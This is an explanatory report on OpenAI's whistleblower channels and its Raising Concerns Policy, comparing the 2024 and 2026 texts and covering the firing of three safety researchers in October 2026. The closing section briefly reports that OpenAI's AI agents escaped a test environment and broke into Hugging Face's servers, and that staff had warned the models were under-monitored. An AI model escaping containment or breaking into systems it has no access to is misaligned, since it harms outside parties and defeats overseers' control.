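OpenAI's current staff can report problems at any hour, anonymously if they wish, through the Integrity Line. The Raising Concerns Policy sets out how the company handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns. Both became widely known after the Vox reports, though the Integrity Line was set up before them.

### What prompted the channels

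On 8 March 2024, more than two months before Piper's first story, OpenAI's board announced that it was creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors. The hotline was one of several governance changes, including a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. The board announced them together with the results of a review of Altman's firing the previous November by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale blamed the firing on a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported for Reuters that the board gave few details of the changes.

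OpenAI has given two start dates for the line. In a blog post, OpenAI (2026) said the line began in April 2024. But Kwon told senators in July 2024 that it began in March, according to the letter in which Warren and Trahan (2024) questioned the company about it. No known document from April 2024 settles the matter. Kwon may have meant the date of the board's announcement, and the blog post may refer to the day the line opened. The line was public knowledge by 4 June, when OpenAI mentioned its "integrity hotline" in reply to the Right to Warn letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

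Kwon said his team noticed the equity clause around April as well. That discovery can't have prompted the hotline either, because the board had already announced the hotline by then. If OpenAI's dates are right, then for several weeks the company offered current staff an anonymous way to complain while still asking departing staff never to criticise it.

The Vox episode is a much better explanation for the policy's publication. OpenAI (2024) published a three-page version dated October, five months after the reports. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives OpenAI as an example of a company that published its policy after pressure over attempts to silence insiders. OpenAI gives a more general reason for having the policy, which is that rigorous debate helps to make AI safe.

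The senators' letters and the SEC complaint came between the Vox reports and the policy's publication, so they may also have contributed. No source says that they did, but the policy's text is consistent with that, since it states that OpenAI does not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC, which was the subject of the complaint. AIWI's campaign for published policies came too late to have influenced its publication, because The Information dates the campaign to 2025.

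The revision of 12 January 2026 has more possible causes. California's SB 53, which regulates the safety of the most advanced AI models and includes whistleblower protections, had taken effect on 1 January. In the new policy, OpenAI (2026) names the law, links to it and tells staff how to report breaches to the state's attorney general. OpenAI has not said that SB 53 prompted the revision, but the law very probably influenced at least those passages. The Information reported that OpenAI and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That lobbying makes it less likely that the change was purely voluntary.

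AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy and discussed it with the company's leaders. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI told the group that it was already rewriting the policy. If so, AIWI did not prompt the revision, though it could still have influenced the new version. The Information noted that Anthropic had taken similar steps first, so competition may also have played a part.

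### How OpenAI handles a report

Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague has deleted records OpenAI had to keep for a lawsuit. Under the 2026 policy this is misconduct. She can tell her manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team or the company's security investigators, or use the Integrity Line. OpenAI then follows these steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge her report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigating team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
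3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. OpenAI gives her an update within 30 days of her report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells her when it has resolved the matter.
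6. If the case concerned retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing it, to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation.

The 30-day limit applies to the update, and OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The fourth step works less well the more senior the accused person is, and the policy does not specify who the appropriate manager would be for an allegation against the chief executive.

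Suppose the same engineer thinks the tests planned for a new model are not thorough enough to catch a dangerous ability. OpenAI treats this as an AI safety concern and would prefer that she first raise it in her normal work, with colleagues who know the context. But she can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

Compliance then consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end there. Otherwise, Compliance can take the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews models' capabilities before release, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. The review has no deadline, but Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when it is over.

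OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping this process informal. Researchers often disagree in good faith about how risky a model is, and formally investigating every disagreement would be slow and would put colleagues under suspicion. But the review mainly examines how the company reached a decision, and well-informed people can still take reckless risks. An employee who believes the leaders understand the danger and are going ahead anyway would gain little from hearing that the right people made the decision.

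The two kinds of report are also hard to tell apart in practice. The policy treats an intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. An engineer who notices that a team skipped a required test usually won't know whether the team did so on purpose. Compliance would presumably have to choose a process before anyone had investigated.

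### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety concerns | Breaches of law, regulation or company policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Anonymity | Anonymous reports allowed; staff may not try to identify the reporter | Anonymous reports allowed, with replies through the line; OpenAI says it cannot get identifying metadata |
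| Outside reporting | OpenAI does not prohibit reports to enforcement agencies | Staff may report to authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first |

The wider definition of a safety concern is the biggest improvement. Under the 2024 text, a worry about a launch that broke no rule counted as a concern about a business decision. OpenAI referred such concerns to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team whose judgement the employee doubted.

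The 2026 revision removed the 2024 policy's ban on staff seeking out the identity of anyone who reported anonymously through the line. Hiding the metadata does not fully replace the ban. If a report describes a meeting that four people attended, for example, a manager can try to work out who wrote it without any technical help.

The new wording on outside reporting addresses the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC about prior consent. But the 2024 text expressly mentioned giving documents to agencies, while the 2026 text mentions only reporting concerns. The 2026 text also classes taking documents out of OpenAI's systems as theft "unless protected by law". Someone who wanted to show a regulator an internal test report would probably need a lawyer to explain what that exception covers.

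AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines. The deadlines were a change, since OpenAI had said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy contained no specific timelines.

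AIWI still found it unclear how independent Compliance was from Legal, HR and the executives. It found no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with, and no assurance that they could enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond their existing legal rights. Outside the EU, the policy does not require OpenAI to get an employee's consent before revealing their identity to others.

SB 53, as AIWI describes it, requires several things that the policy does not promise:

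- monthly updates to whistleblowers during an investigation;
- quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors;
- a yearly notice telling staff about their rights;
- a separate process when the allegation involves senior leaders.

AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of these in practice without saying so in the policy. The group also credited the company for opening the anonymous channel to all staff, since SB 53 focuses mainly on employees responsible for critical safety risks.

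OpenAI does not publish figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Warren and Trahan asked for these figures in 2024, including how many reports reached the board. Without them, outsiders can judge the policy's wording but have little idea how well it works. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of eight AI companies with a public whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not judge even the wording of the others' policies.

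AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. One reason is that the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who follows OpenAI's advice and reports evidence of securities fraud only internally would therefore lack that protection, though other laws might help her.

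### Whether the policy would have helped in 2024

If OpenAI had published the October 2024 policy a year earlier, an employee could have used it to complain about the exit agreement. The policy let employees raise concerns with their manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, but she might not have trusted HR or Legal because the vice president of people and the general counsel had both signed the separation letter. The 2026 version would have served her better because it put Compliance in charge and added a check for conflicts of interest.

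The policy would do less for someone who had already left OpenAI. It applies to "OpenAI Personnel", meaning employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to the company. Former employees are covered only by the EU appendix, which protects them and shareholders where EU law requires it. Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, could not rely on the policy if she had worked in San Francisco, but a former colleague from an EU office might be able to.

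The policy does not mention equity. OpenAI defines retaliation as "any adverse action" taken because someone used their rights under the policy, so excluding a current employee from a tender offer for that reason would probably count. Maya would have to rely on the promises OpenAI made to former staff in 2024.

The policy also restricts public disclosure much more than reports to regulators. Staff may report to any government body, but the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. This rule covers confidential information, so it does not stop anyone from criticizing the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it used nondisparagement clauses only in mutual agreements, but that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. In its 2026 blog post, OpenAI added that former employees, too, may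 not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures. They are in much the same position as Kokotajlo was after he refused to sign the exit agreement.

EU staff have somewhat more freedom to take concerns to the media or a civil society group. The appendix says the law may protect them for doing so if an earlier report has failed, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation.

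### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's rules on sharing information with outsiders became the subject of a public dispute when the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

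Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate a serious incident that summer, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days to examine what had happened. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for both groups.

The three researchers published a letter on 8 October addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Under the policy, Compliance can escalate a safety concern to both bodies. The researchers denied mishandling information and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

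NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the employees described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said she was accused of accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

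OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including continued work with outside researchers.

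Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that covers the case. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

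The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for privacy. Their deletion also removed a record that might have cleared the researchers. Using Signal could itself have been a violation, because the Raising Concerns Policy lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It is not known whether OpenAI relied on that rule.

The three fired researchers probably have little legal protection as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote that California law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers, because he did not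 know what they had shared.

The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns. It does not establish the alleged leak either, because the company has not said publicly what information they allegedly disclosed or which rule each person broke. Korbak's case is the hardest to assess because talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI's rule against unauthorised disclosure would not apply to anything it had authorised him to tell METR, but if he went further, the policy does not protect him, because METR is not a government authority.

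On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the two employees raised their concern directly with the people in charge, much as the policy recommends, but this did not lead to better monitoring before the breach. The representatives asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly.
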